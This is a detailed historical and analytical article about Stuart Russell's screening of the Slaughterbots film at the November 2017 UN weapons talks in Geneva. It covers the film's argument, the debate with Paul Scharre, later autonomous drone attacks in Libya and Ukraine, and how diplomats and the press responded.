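# The Slaughterbots screening at the UN weapons talks in Geneva, November 2017

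## How the film came to be shown in Geneva

On Monday 13 November 2017, Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, showed *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film about swarms of small killer drones, at the United Nations in Geneva. The screening took place over lunch on the first day of formal UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, had paid for the film. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (the Campaign), a coalition of non-governmental organisations seeking to ban such weapons, hosted the event.

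### The weapons and the treaty

A lethal autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It needs no awareness or ill will to do this. Russell (2022), in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, compared its autonomy to that of a chess program. People write the program and start it, but it then chooses its own moves, in positions nobody has seen before. An autonomous weapon likewise chooses a target from what its camera picks up after launch, which its operator could not have known when launching it.

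A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a human operator still decides whom to fire on. Wareham (2017), the Campaign's coordinator, described armed drones as part of a trend towards autonomy in the editorial *The urgent need to retain human control of weapon systems*, but treated that human decision as the dividing line. Russell also leaves out antimissile defences, which work on their own but shoot at missiles, not people. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he said that it upsets American officials "terribly" when people call autonomous weapons drones, because they do not want their piloted aircraft covered by a treaty.

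Governments had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons by November 2017. The Netherlands proposed one, which Teicher (2017) quoted in full in *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems*. It had two extra conditions: the targets must match criteria set in advance, and the humans who deploy the weapon must understand that nobody can stop the attack once it has begun. Read strictly, this definition would exclude any weapon with a working recall button. The Campaign preferred to speak of weapons that fire "without meaningful human control", a broader but less precise description. Some delegations saw the insistence on a definition as a sort of filibuster, according to Teicher, an adviser to the ICT4Peace Foundation, which took part in the meeting.

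The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons causing unnecessary suffering. States add protocols to it for particular weapons. In 1995 they adopted one against blinding lasers, which nobody had yet used, and campaigners cite it as proof that a pre-emptive ban is possible. The CCW had 125 member states by late 2017, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, according to *States convene to discuss killer robots* (2017), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' guide to the meeting. Its bodies decide by consensus, so any one member could block a treaty there, and the members included the countries with the largest weapons programmes.

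States had first discussed autonomous weapons at the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013, a month after the Campaign's launch, and the CCW took up the subject at the end of that year. It held three informal meetings of about a week each, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 its members replaced these with a Group of Governmental Experts, a formal body open to every member state. The group's mandate allowed it to discuss the weapons but not to negotiate a protocol on them.

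The group should have met in April 2017. Officials moved that session to August and later cancelled it, because several states had not paid their dues. Brazil owed 70 percent of the debt, and Wareham wrote in the *Report on Activities* for November 2017 that it had paid nothing since 2010. Brazil paid what it owed in the autumn, and the experts finally met on 13 November, with 86 countries taking part and the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill chairing.

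The Campaign could attend the official sessions and make statements, but only states could submit working papers or make decisions. To speak at greater length, it had to hold a side event, a meeting alongside the official talks with no power over their outcome. Attendance at side events is optional for delegates.

### From an email to a film

Russell became involved in February 2013, when Human Rights Watch emailed to ask him to support a new campaign against killer robots. The email raised the possibility that these robots might shoot children playing with toy guns. Russell was a natural choice because he had studied artificial intelligence for more than three decades, had worked for over ten years on verification for the nuclear test-ban treaty, and belonged to the organisation's Northern California committee. The email puzzled him at first. He replied that computer scientists might begin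 with a professional code of conduct that included a rule against designing algorithms that can decide to kill humans.

He later thought that the emphasis on accidental killings was a strategic mistake. It drew attention away from how the weapons would change warfare and the balance of power. It also helped the other side, because American and British delegates could answer that more accurate machines would spare civilians.

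In 2015 the CCW invited him to address its second informal meeting. He set out to explain what autonomy meant, whether anyone could build autonomous weapons, and the arguments for and against them. He found the campaigners oddly cautious about how soon the weapons could be built. Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners were saying that they might arrive within 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics told him "18 months, tops". He decided against a moral appeal because he thought governments that distrust one another's morals would not disarm on moral grounds. Instead, he argued that a ban was in each state's own interest. If no weapon needs its own operator, one person can launch any number of them at once, a property known as scalability, and he argued that no state should want its enemies to own such cheap weapons of mass destruction.

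A blogger covering the meeting for The New Atlantis (2015) reported that Russell asked the audience where an arms race would end, and told them that physics, rather than AI, would limit what the weapons could do. To balance the panel, the organisers had included Paul Scharre, who had helped shape American policy on autonomous weapons.

Russell's speech appealed to the great powers' self-interest, but he wrote that it made him unpopular with the Americans and the British, who in his view wanted to keep their military lead over any rival. He was extremely popular, he wrote, with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela. Two of those countries already supported a ban. Pakistan had called for one in 2013 and Cuba in 2014, according to Wareham's list of national positions.

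Russell concluded that the scientists would need "more than PowerPoint presentations". In July 2015 FLI released their open letter calling for a ban. By his count, 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed it. The *Financial Times* also came out in support. Russell gave dozens of talks, took part in hundreds of media interviews and events, and led a delegation of scientists to the White House.

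None of this changed how most people pictured autonomous weapons. Newspapers kept illustrating the subject with robots from the *Terminator* films, which made the weapons look like science fiction and suggested that the danger was machines becoming conscious and hating humans. Officials were no better informed. Russell told Crowder about a meeting in which a very senior Defense Department official said, in all seriousness, that his experts saw no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the conscious network in those films. Nobody in the campaign had been worried about that. Russell reasoned that if this official didn't understand what they were talking about, probably nobody else did, and that a video could show people what the campaign meant.

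### Who made it

Russell wrote a one-page treatment. He then happened to meet some people who could produce a film, and they traded ideas until the producers came back with a script. The script kept little of his treatment. The scene that most viewers remember, in which a chief executive presents the drone on stage as if it were a new phone, came entirely from the production company. Russell thought the title also came from the company, whose team picked it from 10 or 15 candidates. They got the money from FLI only after they had roughly agreed on a script.

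Space Digital, a production and visual effects firm at MediaCityUK in Salford, near Manchester, made the film, and Stewart Sugg directed it. The firm's managing director, Matthew Nelson, said in MediaCityUK's *Space Digital produces US hit short film 'Slaughterbots'* that the crew filmed on location at Hertfordshire University, in Peterborough and in Edinburgh, and that the finished film has 150 visual effects shots. No real drone appears as the weapon. Crowder assumed that the drone in the opening scene was a remote-controlled model, but Russell explained that even the one resting in the executive's hand was computer-generated.

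Accounts differ on who approached whom. MediaCityUK's publicists wrote that FLI approached Space Digital directly, and director Stewart Sugg's own page, *Slaughterbots*, describes the work as commissioned by FLI. Russell said that the idea and the script came first and FLI came in afterwards. His account is more detailed and he gave it within weeks of the release, so it is probably the better guide to the order of events, though FLI may well have signed the formal commission. The Campaign supplied the room but did not make the film, contrary to some early press reports.

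### Online first, then on screen

Sources disagree by a day on when the film came out. *The urgent fight to stop Slaughterbots*, a page on the film's campaign website, gives the release date as Monday 13 November, as does FLI's announcement, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017). Teicher wrote that the film appeared on the eve of the conference, and *AI activists make a movie about killer robots* (Boyle, 2017) was already describing its contents on Sunday 12 November.

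The best witness to the film's online release is the journalist Benjamin Romano, then an editor in Seattle. In Xconomy's *Campaign Against Killer Robots Depicts Bleak Future as Nations Meet*, he wrote that he had watched it on Sunday night before bed, after finding it on the technology site GeekWire. Seattle is nine hours behind Geneva, so late Sunday evening there was already Monday morning at the UN, which may account for some of the confusion about the date. Either way, the film was online some hours before Russell showed it. When Russell later wrote that it "premiered" at the CCW meeting, he must have meant its first showing to an audience in a room.

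### The side event of 13 November

The United Nations' *Session Program* (2017) gave the Campaign the slot from 13:00 to 15:00, between the morning's opening statements and the afternoon's expert panel. The Campaign's flyer advertised a shorter meeting, from 13:15 to 14:45, titled "Rationale for Banning Fully Autonomous Weapons". The flyer listed the venue as Conference Room XXVII, but the Campaign's online guide listed Room XXII.

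The flyer did not mention Russell or a film. The women's peace league WILPF reprinted it that same Monday in its newsletter for delegates, listing Wareham as moderator, one introductory speaker and four others. Russell may have joined the programme late, or the organisers may have kept the film back as a surprise. Russell did show the film. Wareham recorded the screening in her report on the Campaign's activities, and Cussins and Teicher both mention it.

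Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, gave the introductory remarks. He drew attention to two open letters that researchers had published a week earlier, on 6 November. In one, which Walsh had organised, more than 120 Australian experts asked Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull to make Australia the 20th country to call for a ban. The other asked Justin Trudeau to do the same for Canada, and the researchers who wrote it included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known names in the field. Wareham reported more than 135 signatures on the Canadian letter, while Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada, writing alongside Wareham in the newsletter, reported more than 200.

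Russell screened the film, which runs for 7 minutes and 47 seconds, and promoted a new website to go with it. The rest of the programme was of a more usual kind for Geneva, with campaigners presenting new publications:

- Denise Garcia, of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of academics, brought a handout of frequently asked questions. The flyer had promised that she would cover the security implications of weapons without meaningful human control.
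- Daan Kayser, of the Dutch peace organisation PAX, presented two reports. One, by Frank Slijper, traced growing autonomy in existing weapons, among them loitering munitions and unmanned bombers. Kayser had written the other, a survey of where European governments stood.
- Richard Moyes spoke for Article 36, a British group that takes its name from the treaty article requiring states to check whether new weapons are lawful. He had a briefing note on how such reviews could test for meaningful human control.
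- Ara Marcen Naval, of Amnesty International, talked about human rights, and in particular about the likelihood that police forces would use the weapons. The Campaign had complained beforehand that human rights were missing completely from the official agenda.

There are few eyewitness accounts of the screening. Wareham's account lists who presented what, Teicher gives the screening half a sentence, and neither describes the audience. The closest thing to a press report from the room is a quotation in *Calls mount for action on 'killer robots' after UN talks (Update)* (Agence France-Presse, 2017), which says Walsh told a side event that week, "These will be weapons of mass destruction". The article does not name the event, but it was very likely this one, because the Campaign held only one side event during the experts' five-day meeting and Walsh spoke at it.

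Russell also spoke that day on the official technology panel, which began at 15:00. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2017) lists him fifth of six speakers. This was a formal session of the expert group where government delegations asked questions, and it may be where the Russian ambassador made the angry objection that Russell later recalled. Acheson's *Confronting reality* (2017) reports that Russell told the delegates nobody could seriously question whether autonomous weapons were feasible, only whether they could comply with the laws of war. He added that even compliance would not be enough, and that states should class them as weapons of mass destruction.

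## What the film argues, and whether the argument holds

The film that Russell showed over lunch cuts between two stories. In one, the chief executive of an arms company demonstrates a drone about the size of a biscuit, which recognises a person's face, flies to them and kills them with a small explosive charge. He then offers his customers far larger attacks, in which a swarm kills everyone who fits a chosen description and spares other people. In the other story, swarms kill members of the US Congress and then students at universities in several countries, and nobody can tell who sent them.

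Russell appears at the end and tells viewers that the film is "more than just speculation" because it shows "the results of integrating and miniaturizing technologies we already have", as quoted in Slashdot's *Musk-Backed 'Slaughterbots' Video Will Warn the UN About Killer Microdrones*. He warns that letting machines choose to kill people would be devastating to security and freedom, and asks viewers to help prevent it.

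Taken together, the stories and the closing remarks make an argument in five steps:

1. The component technologies already exist.
2. A weapon without an operator can be small and cheap, and one person can launch any number of them.
3. Armies will therefore buy such weapons in bulk, and the weapons will spread to other states and to terrorists.
4. Defences will not stop enough of them.
5. They will therefore become weapons of mass destruction unless states ban them.

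Russell had argued in his 2015 address to the CCW that autonomous weapons were feasible. Such a weapon has to move, perceive its surroundings, make tactical decisions and kill. Russell later wrote that machines could already do each of these things in 2015, and that combining them would not be difficult. He thought a weapon was in one respect easier to design than a self-driving car, because a weapon that works 80 percent of the time is good enough for an army, while a car cannot make any mistakes.

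### One person, a thousand weapons

Flying a thousand remotely piloted drones at once takes about a thousand pilots, and an army that wants to fly ten thousand has to find, train and pay nine thousand more. One person can launch a thousand autonomous drones, or ten thousand. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021), Russell compared autonomous drones to Google, which answers billions of queries a day by adding computers rather than people.

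In between, software might do enough of the flying for one pilot to manage ten drones, so a thousand drones would need a hundred pilots. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drones and unconventional weapons, explained on the same podcast why that ratio cannot rise very far. A security guard can watch 50 screens because they show empty corridors. In a battle everything moves and the enemy is trying to hide, so one person can follow far fewer. As long as a human has to approve each strike, the number of people available limits the size of the attack.

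Removing the people from a weapon also makes it smaller and cheaper. Russell told Breaking Defense (2019) that robotic tanks worried him much less than small drones. A new American M1A2 tank cost around $9 million, and there were "far cheaper ways to flatten a city".

Pilots are only part of the cost of an attack, though, and some older weapons don't need them either. An army can already fire missiles at a set of map coordinates. Autonomy adds the ability to send many weapons after people whose exact location the sender does not know. Russell's worst case is therefore a selective attack, in which a swarm could kill the members of one ethnic or religious group in a city and leave the buildings standing. He also thought that such a war could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious line, whereas everyone would notice the first use of a nuclear weapon.

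The worry about deliberate massacres differs from the older one about accidental killings, which Russell thought campaigners had overemphasised. As recognition software improves, accidents should become rarer, and some people argue that armies then have a duty to use it. But the same improvement makes a deliberate massacre easier to carry out. Russell wrote that people who claim accurate machines spare civilians are assuming that armies will use them much as they use piloted drones now. If more parties use them, more often and against different targets, civilian deaths could rise even as accuracy improves.

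Kallenborn thought accidents still mattered. If each of 10,000 drones has a 1% chance of choosing the wrong target, about 100 will. If the drones share information, one drone's mistake can spread to all 10,000.

### Scharre's objections

The film's best-known critic was Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who had been on a panel with Russell in 2015. The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published his article *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* on 22 December 2017. He thought the film worked very well as propaganda but wrote that it "fails miserably" as a substantive argument for a ban.

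Scharre did not deny that somebody could build the drone. He objected to four assumptions about what would happen next. Robert Marks (2018), an engineer at Baylor University who took Scharre's side, quoted them in an article that was also called *Slaughterbots*:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones to use as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
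- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre said these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". Russell replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of FLI. Scharre called their reply thorough and published a rejoinder in February. Russell has also defended most of the disputed points in interviews.

Scharre doubted that governments would mass-produce the drones in order to commit mass murder, but the film's plot doesn't require them to. In his own summary, militaries build the drones and terrorists then get hold of them, so the story only requires armies to buy large numbers for ordinary warfare. Russell described the same route to Harter and Whittell of *The New European*, saying the weapons would be "cheap, effective, unattributable and easily proliferated once major powers initiate mass production".

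Scharre's argument about defences was stronger. In the film people are helpless, which he called a farce. "Every military technology has a countermeasure", he wrote, and the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam or catch small drones. He said chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Russell expected countermeasures too, and in Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?* he described electromagnetic weapons and clouds of defending drones. Asked whether anything would be effective against millions of attackers, he laughed and said, "I feel like we don't want to find out." His answer is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that defences would fail. A Lawfare contributor who had no part in the exchange was closer to Russell's view, judging that mass production would be easy and that the ability to defend against such an attack was limited.

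The last two assumptions concern terrorists. Scharre conceded that nobody could keep the basic technology away from them. Anyone can already turn a hobby drone into a crude autonomous weapon, just as anyone can drive a car into a crowd. A treaty would not change that, but it might prevent mass production, and so the stock of finished weapons that somebody could steal or buy by the thousand. Russell, unlike Scharre, did not trust governments to guard such a stock.

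In his rejoinder, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) pointed to two recent attacks by armed groups, one with 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria and one with three remote-controlled boats on an oil tanker in the Red Sea. He predicted more such attacks, with larger numbers and more autonomy, and eventually true swarms. But he thought such groups were unlikely to reach a scale that would justify the term "weapons of mass destruction". He wrote that he and his critics agreed about what was technically possible, and that their disagreement was at least as much about sociology, politics and "how human institutions react to technology" as about the technology itself.

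This seems right, and it explains why the exchange settled so little. An engineer can show that a drone will fly and recognise a face, but whether armies will order a million of them, and lose some, depends on what governments do, and in early 2018 there was little evidence of what they would do. About three years after the film's release, a commenter on the essay *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* wrote that nobody seemed to be openly developing such drones, and took this as a sign that they were not that easy to make or that useful.

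### Autonomous attacks in Libya and Ukraine

Russell's first real-world example is from Libya. According to a 2021 UN report, Kargu-2 drones, which are Turkish-made and the size of a dinner plate, attacked retreating members of one faction in the civil war in 2020. Russell wrote that the drones did this autonomously. But the words he quotes from the report are "hunted down and remotely engaged", and "remotely" could mean that a person was operating them. On the FLI podcast he noted that the manufacturer advertised autonomous attack and face recognition. That is good evidence of what the company was selling, but not of how anyone used the drone in Libya. As a writer for Longreads noted, it is difficult to prove that there was no human anywhere in the loop.

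Five years later, analysts still did not agree that Libya was the first case. Gerald Mako, in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), wrote that a Ukrainian test would be the first if it were confirmed. In mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar, ten drones reportedly cut their link to their operators, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, and its official position is that it does not deploy such weapons.

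The evidence is much better for a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported for *The New York Times* that a small drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two other people. Ukrainian investigators concluded from the wreckage that the drone had no pilot. It carried a camera and a small commercial computer but no antenna, and its software showed which kinds of object it had been trained to attack. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), it flew in a group of about six, none of which sent out radio signals.

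Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war. Reporters saw two similar drones that had failed to explode, and the chip company Nvidia confirmed from the reporters' photographs that the drones' computers were its products. Meduza noted that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Even so, the account is specific and probably correct. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, said these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

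The attack was still very different from those in the film. Russian operators had picked the petrol station, and the drone only had to select an object there, most likely a propane tank, which it missed. It was an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, because it made the final selection itself. But unlike the film's drones, it was not searching for a face, and it killed three people whom, as far as anyone knows, neither the operators nor the software had selected. The attack illustrates the older worry about accidents better than the one Russell wanted people to have.

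CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reaches a similar view of the V2U, another Russian drone. It says the V2U probably selects its own targets and coordinates with others in a group, which takes it closer to a swarm, but calls this "functional independence" rather than comprehensive autonomy. Scharre described the same pattern more generally in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that armies are automating one task after another, much as carmakers have done on the way to self-driving cars.

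### Production, spread and defence

Mass production no longer looks fanciful. According to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, President Putin put Russia's output at 1.5 million drones. Most drones in the war still have human pilots or fly to preset coordinates, so the figure isn't evidence of mass-produced autonomous weapons, but it does show that a government will buy small, disposable aircraft in the quantities Russell had in mind. Armies also have strong reasons, unrelated to mass murder, to remove the pilots. Pilots have become prime targets, and a drone that takes no orders in flight has no control signal for the enemy to jam.

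The weapons have not spread in quite the way the film imagined, from a large arms company to terrorists. The CSIS analysts found that civilian engineers and volunteers often built new Russian drones first, at what the analysts call the "garage" level, and that the state then paid to mass-produce the ones that worked in battle. The Molniya, the type that hit Zaporizhzhia, began this way. Despite sanctions, more than half of the AI-related components that investigators recovered from Russian drones came from companies based in the United States. Nvidia does not sell its small computer in Russia, but buyers can get it on resale markets for a few hundred dollars (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). All this supports Russell's view that governments cannot contain the technology and, equally, Scharre's view that the ingredients are already too common for anyone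 to ban.

The war in Ukraine has produced evidence for both sides of the argument about defences. Ukraine has protected itself with jamming, guns, missiles, nets and interceptor drones, and Varenikova (2026) reported in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* that AI-driven systems had already brought down dozens of Russian drones. Felix Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, wrote that 75 percent of some types of drone never reach their targets. So Scharre was right that countermeasures would appear. But Choussat also pointed out that drones have decided battles despite those losses, that jamming does not stop a drone that makes its own decisions, and that defences protecting a base or a road cannot cover a whole city. Nobody has yet tested a city's defences against a large autonomous swarm, so the evidence on that point is no better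 than it was in 2018.

### Whether swarms are weapons of mass destruction

In a study for a US Air Force research centre, Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, gave the most careful answer so far. The US government alone had used 20 different definitions of the term, so he asked instead why people set nuclear, chemical and biological weapons apart from the rest. He found three reasons, and checked drone swarms against each:

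| What sets these weapons apart | Do drone swarms share it? |
|---|---|
| They can kill very large numbers of people | Yes, if the swarm is large enough, though swarms are less lethal than the older weapons |
| Their users cannot spare civilians | Only if the swarm is armed and fully autonomous |
| They kill by unusual means, such as disease or radiation | No |

Kallenborn concluded that armed, fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction. This supports Russell, one of five people he thanked for comments on the study, but his reasoning differs from the film's. He classed the swarms this way partly because software could not yet tell soldiers from civilians, whereas the danger in the film is that the software identifies its victims perfectly. Better recognition would therefore weaken Kallenborn's moral objection but increase Russell's fear. Kallenborn also thought that swarms would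 be a poor deterrent compared with nuclear weapons, because there are so many ways to defend against them. He found no case in combat of a true swarm, in which drones adjust to one another without a human coordinating them. The closest was the attack in Syria that Scharre had also cited, and the Russians said that nobody was hurt in it.

In July 2026 Choussat revived the argument in a stronger form. Mass drone attacks on civilians, he wrote, are "held back more by ethics and military opportunity cost" than by engineering. Armies still need pilots because a machine in battle has to tell friend from enemy, see through camouflage and cope with defences. An attacker who does not care whom he kills does not need a machine that can do these things. Choussat thought such weapons would appeal less to the great powers, which already have nuclear weapons, than to weaker states that want a deterrent,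 so he disagreed with Kallenborn about their value as one. He was less definite about timing than his thesis suggests, since he allowed that a cheap version might still be some years away. He also describes an indiscriminate weapon, so even if he is entirely right, it does not follow that anyone can yet kill only the people on one side, as the executive in the film offers to do.

In a comment titled *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, a reader of the essay raised the more basic objection that people who want to kill civilians at random already have cheaper and simpler ways to do it, and that terrorists use them. Scharre had made much the same point about cars. This somewhat weakens the case for fearing terrorists with swarms, but it does less to weaken the case for fearing governments, which might pay a good deal for a weapon that can pick out its victims and leaves no trace of who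 sent it.

On the question of what to do, Russell says the great powers have faced this choice before. In 1966 American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that biological weapons would become cheap and widespread weapons of mass extermination. His successor, Nixon, decided that the weapons would make the United States less safe and renounced them in 1969, and a treaty followed. The parallel holds for cost. But armies had little everyday use for biological weapons, whereas drones have ordinary military value, which Choussat gives as one reason restrictions on them are so hard to enforce. Russia and Ukraine are both testing autonomous drones in their war.

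## How diplomats and the press received it

Hardly anyone wrote down what the delegates thought of *Slaughterbots*. Delegates did not have to attend the lunchtime event, and Wareham's report on it does not list which governments sent someone. About four years later, Russell made public the only reaction that has been attributed to a particular diplomat.

### The Russian ambassador

In his 2022 article, Russell wrote that the Russian ambassador responded to his presentation by asking angrily, "Why are we discussing science fiction?" The ambassador added that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

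Russell has told this story at least three times, and the details vary. In an interview about his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, excerpted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Reith Lectures*, he remembered the ambassador "sneering and sniffing" and said he had replied that his robotics colleagues could put such a weapon together in a few months with a few graduate students. In Zeta Alpha's *Why cheap autonomous weapons shouldn't be conceived* (2023), he recalled "a whole bunch of ambassadors" in the audience and a forecast of 30 years. In both interviews, he said the Turkish manufacturer announced its Kargu drone three weeks after the exchange, but according to the article, it had done so earlier that year.

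People often misremember such details, but the differences make a second witness more important. The closest to one is Acheson, who reported on the talks for the women's peace league's newsletter. The day after the screening, Acheson wrote that Russia had told Monday's technology panel, on which Russell sat, that the deployment of autonomous weapons was too far away. The panellists disagreed, saying that weapons able to comply with the laws of war were a long way off, but that crude ones, set to attack a single category of people, were ready now. Acheson did not mention an ambassador, any anger or the film.

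The panel came straight after the side event, so Russell could easily have mixed up the two meetings in his memory. A Russian delegate almost certainly told him that day that the weapons were far off, but it is much less certain that the delegate was talking about the film.

Russia had already told a committee of the UN General Assembly in October 2017 that autonomous weapons were "quite a premature topic", according to the extracts in Wareham's report. The forecast of 25 or 30 years was close to what the campaigners themselves had been saying in 2015.

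### The chair and the opponents of a ban

As the talks ended on Friday 17 November, the chair, Amandeep Singh Gill, told reporters that "the robots are not taking over the world. Humans are still in charge." Many later accounts of the film quote this as a reply to it.

Reports from that week give a different reason for the remark. Agence France-Presse's *Calls mount for action on 'killer robots' after UN talks* presented it as an attempt to ease criticism of the slow progress. TheJournal.ie (2017) also described it as a response to complaints about the slow pace, and quoted Gill's warning against "emotionalising or dramatising this issue". In Fox Business' *UN panel to debate 'killer robots' and other AI weapons*, the remark follows a sentence about Hollywood science fiction in general.

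Other writers connected Gill's remark with *Slaughterbots*. In Digital Trends, Mark Austin opened *'Slaughterbots' video is a real plea from scientists to ban killer A.I* with Gill's words, then wrote that Russell and other activists disagreed with him. *Inside the United Nations' effort to regulate autonomous killer robots* (2018) described the same remark as an effort to calm "the rising hysteria" about murderous drone armies. Gill may well have had the film in mind, since it was widely covered in the news by that Friday, but none of these articles quotes him talking about it.

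If he did mean it as an answer to the film, it missed the point. Humans are in charge throughout *Slaughterbots*. Somebody chooses the victims, two men release a swarm from a van, and the drones are dangerous because they do exactly what people tell them to. The American delegation made an argument similar to his on the Wednesday, saying that uncontrollable weapons were not a realistic issue for the CCW, as Acheson (2017) reported in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*

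Gill also had reason to be defensive about the pace of the talks, because several attendees told Defense One (2017) that he was largely to blame for the lack of progress. The reporter noted that Gill's comments and position paper echoed parts of the Russian position, and an anonymous participant agreed that the lack of progress served Russia's interests. But when delegates complained on the Friday that the draft report lacked ambition, Gill told them that he shared their disappointment from a national perspective, according to Wareham.

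Acheson recorded statements by three other governments that sound like verdicts on the film but were made in the general debate, in response to the proposal for a ban. Israel spoke of the "futuristic nature" of the weapons, and the United States and Britain said it was "too early" to support a prohibition. Britain wanted a definition first, while Israel thought it was too early even for that. Britain had also told the General Assembly in October, before anyone outside the production had seen the film, that such weapons "do not and may never exist". All three would probably have said the same things in Geneva if the film had not been shown.

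The same caution applies to delegates who seemed to share his fears. On Monday morning, before the screening, Pakistan warned that autonomous weapons could spread to armed groups "with unimaginable consequences". Australia, which opposed a treaty at that stage, worried about cheap autonomous weapons made from untraceable materials. Both concerns are main themes of the film, but the delegations evidently held them before the screening. Acheson reported that most of the states that spoke after Russell's panel that afternoon thanked the experts for their frank warnings, but they were thanking all six speakers, not praising the film.

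Observers from the ICT4Peace Foundation said the film "set the tone for the public debate", while delegations at the talks were still debating the basics. Teicher gave the example of whether autonomous weapons already existed, a question the film treats as nearly settled.

In the campaigners' own newsletter, Acheson mentioned the film in neither the report on the first day nor the closing editorial, *These are the droids we're looking for* (2017), although the newsletter's publisher had helped to found the Campaign. The editorial compared the reassurances of nuclear-armed states to a line from *Star Wars*, so it would have been an obvious place to mention the film if delegates had been widely discussing it.

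### Coverage and view counts

The press was far more interested. Wareham called the film "central in generating a slew of media coverage" during the two weeks of CCW meetings, which ran from the expert talks to the annual meeting of member states on 22–24 November. Jacob Ware, an intern at Human Rights Watch, collected at least 369 articles in 11 languages, including 161 in English, 58 in Spanish, 55 in German and 9 in Russian.

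That total measures interest in the talks, not in the film. Substantial coverage began on 6 November with the researchers' letters to the Australian and Canadian prime ministers, and 18 of the English articles appeared before the film came out. A few articles have little to do with the talks or the film, such as one on how artificial intelligence saves veterans' lives.

Even so, the press coverage supports Wareham's judgement. CNN, Gizmodo and Motherboard covered the film on 13 or 14 November. The *Evening Standard*, Business Insider, Fox News and the New York *Daily News* followed on 20 and 21 November, after the experts had gone home. The BBC focused on the Edinburgh location. The diplomats had agreed on little except to hold further meetings, and a meeting with that outcome would not normally get this much attention several days later.

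Much of the coverage was fearful in tone. Russell was pleased that CNN had called Slaughterbots "the most nightmarish, dystopian film of 2017". In Xconomy, Romano advised readers not to watch it before bed and found its picture of rogue users "more than plausible". He had just been reading about how the US National Security Agency lost control of cyberweapons that others then used around the world. Crowder wrote more drily, describing how the drone blew open the skull of "a luckless mannequin" and adding that "things get much weirder from there".

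Some editors also published sceptics. *The Guardian* ran an article by Subbarao Kambhampati explaining why he was a pacifist but did not support the Campaign, and CNN ran a comment piece by Scharre on 14 November, more than five weeks before his article attacking the film. *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), a specialist essay on the website of the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, opened with the film's bleak future and then criticised the talks for making little progress towards preventing it.

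Estimates of how many people watched the film differ widely. Scharre's article of 22 December 2017 reported over 2 million views. On 30 April 2018 Davey, writing for FLI in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, put the number at about 60 million, without saying which websites FLI had counted.

Four more months might explain some of this thirtyfold difference. But most of the news coverage came in November, so a more likely explanation, though still a guess, is that FLI added up the views of many copies on social media and news sites, while Scharre used a single counter. Such a total would count some people twice and include others who stopped after a few seconds. Russell had good reason to quote the larger number, but in 2022 he made the safer claim that the film "soon had millions of views".

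### What viewers got wrong

Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the executive's sales pitch was real. He reasonably took this as a sign of how far the technology had come by 2017, since people who build such software evidently saw nothing impossible in it. But machine learning specialists have no special knowledge of explosives or tiny motors, and professional filmmakers had set out to make the product launch look convincing. Russell did not say how many colleagues made the mistake or how long it took them to notice.

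Journalists were more likely to be wrong about who had made the film. Romano credited it to the Campaign on 14 November, and Robotics Law Journal (2018) still did so in March, writing that the Campaign "has created a short film" to support its case. Common Dreams correctly named Russell and FLI as the makers and described the Campaign as the event's host. The confusion is understandable, since the Campaign wanted the same ban, but it made the Campaign look responsible for a scenario that it had not written and that differed from its long-standing emphasis on accidental killings.

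Digital Trends misquoted Russell as saying that the film showed the results of "integrating and militarizing" existing technologies. He said "miniaturizing", and the error changed the film's argument because the small size of the weapons was central to his warning.

### Replacing the Terminator

In 2022 Russell wrote that stills from *Slaughterbots* had gradually begun to replace Terminator pictures in news articles, which he called a pleasing side effect.

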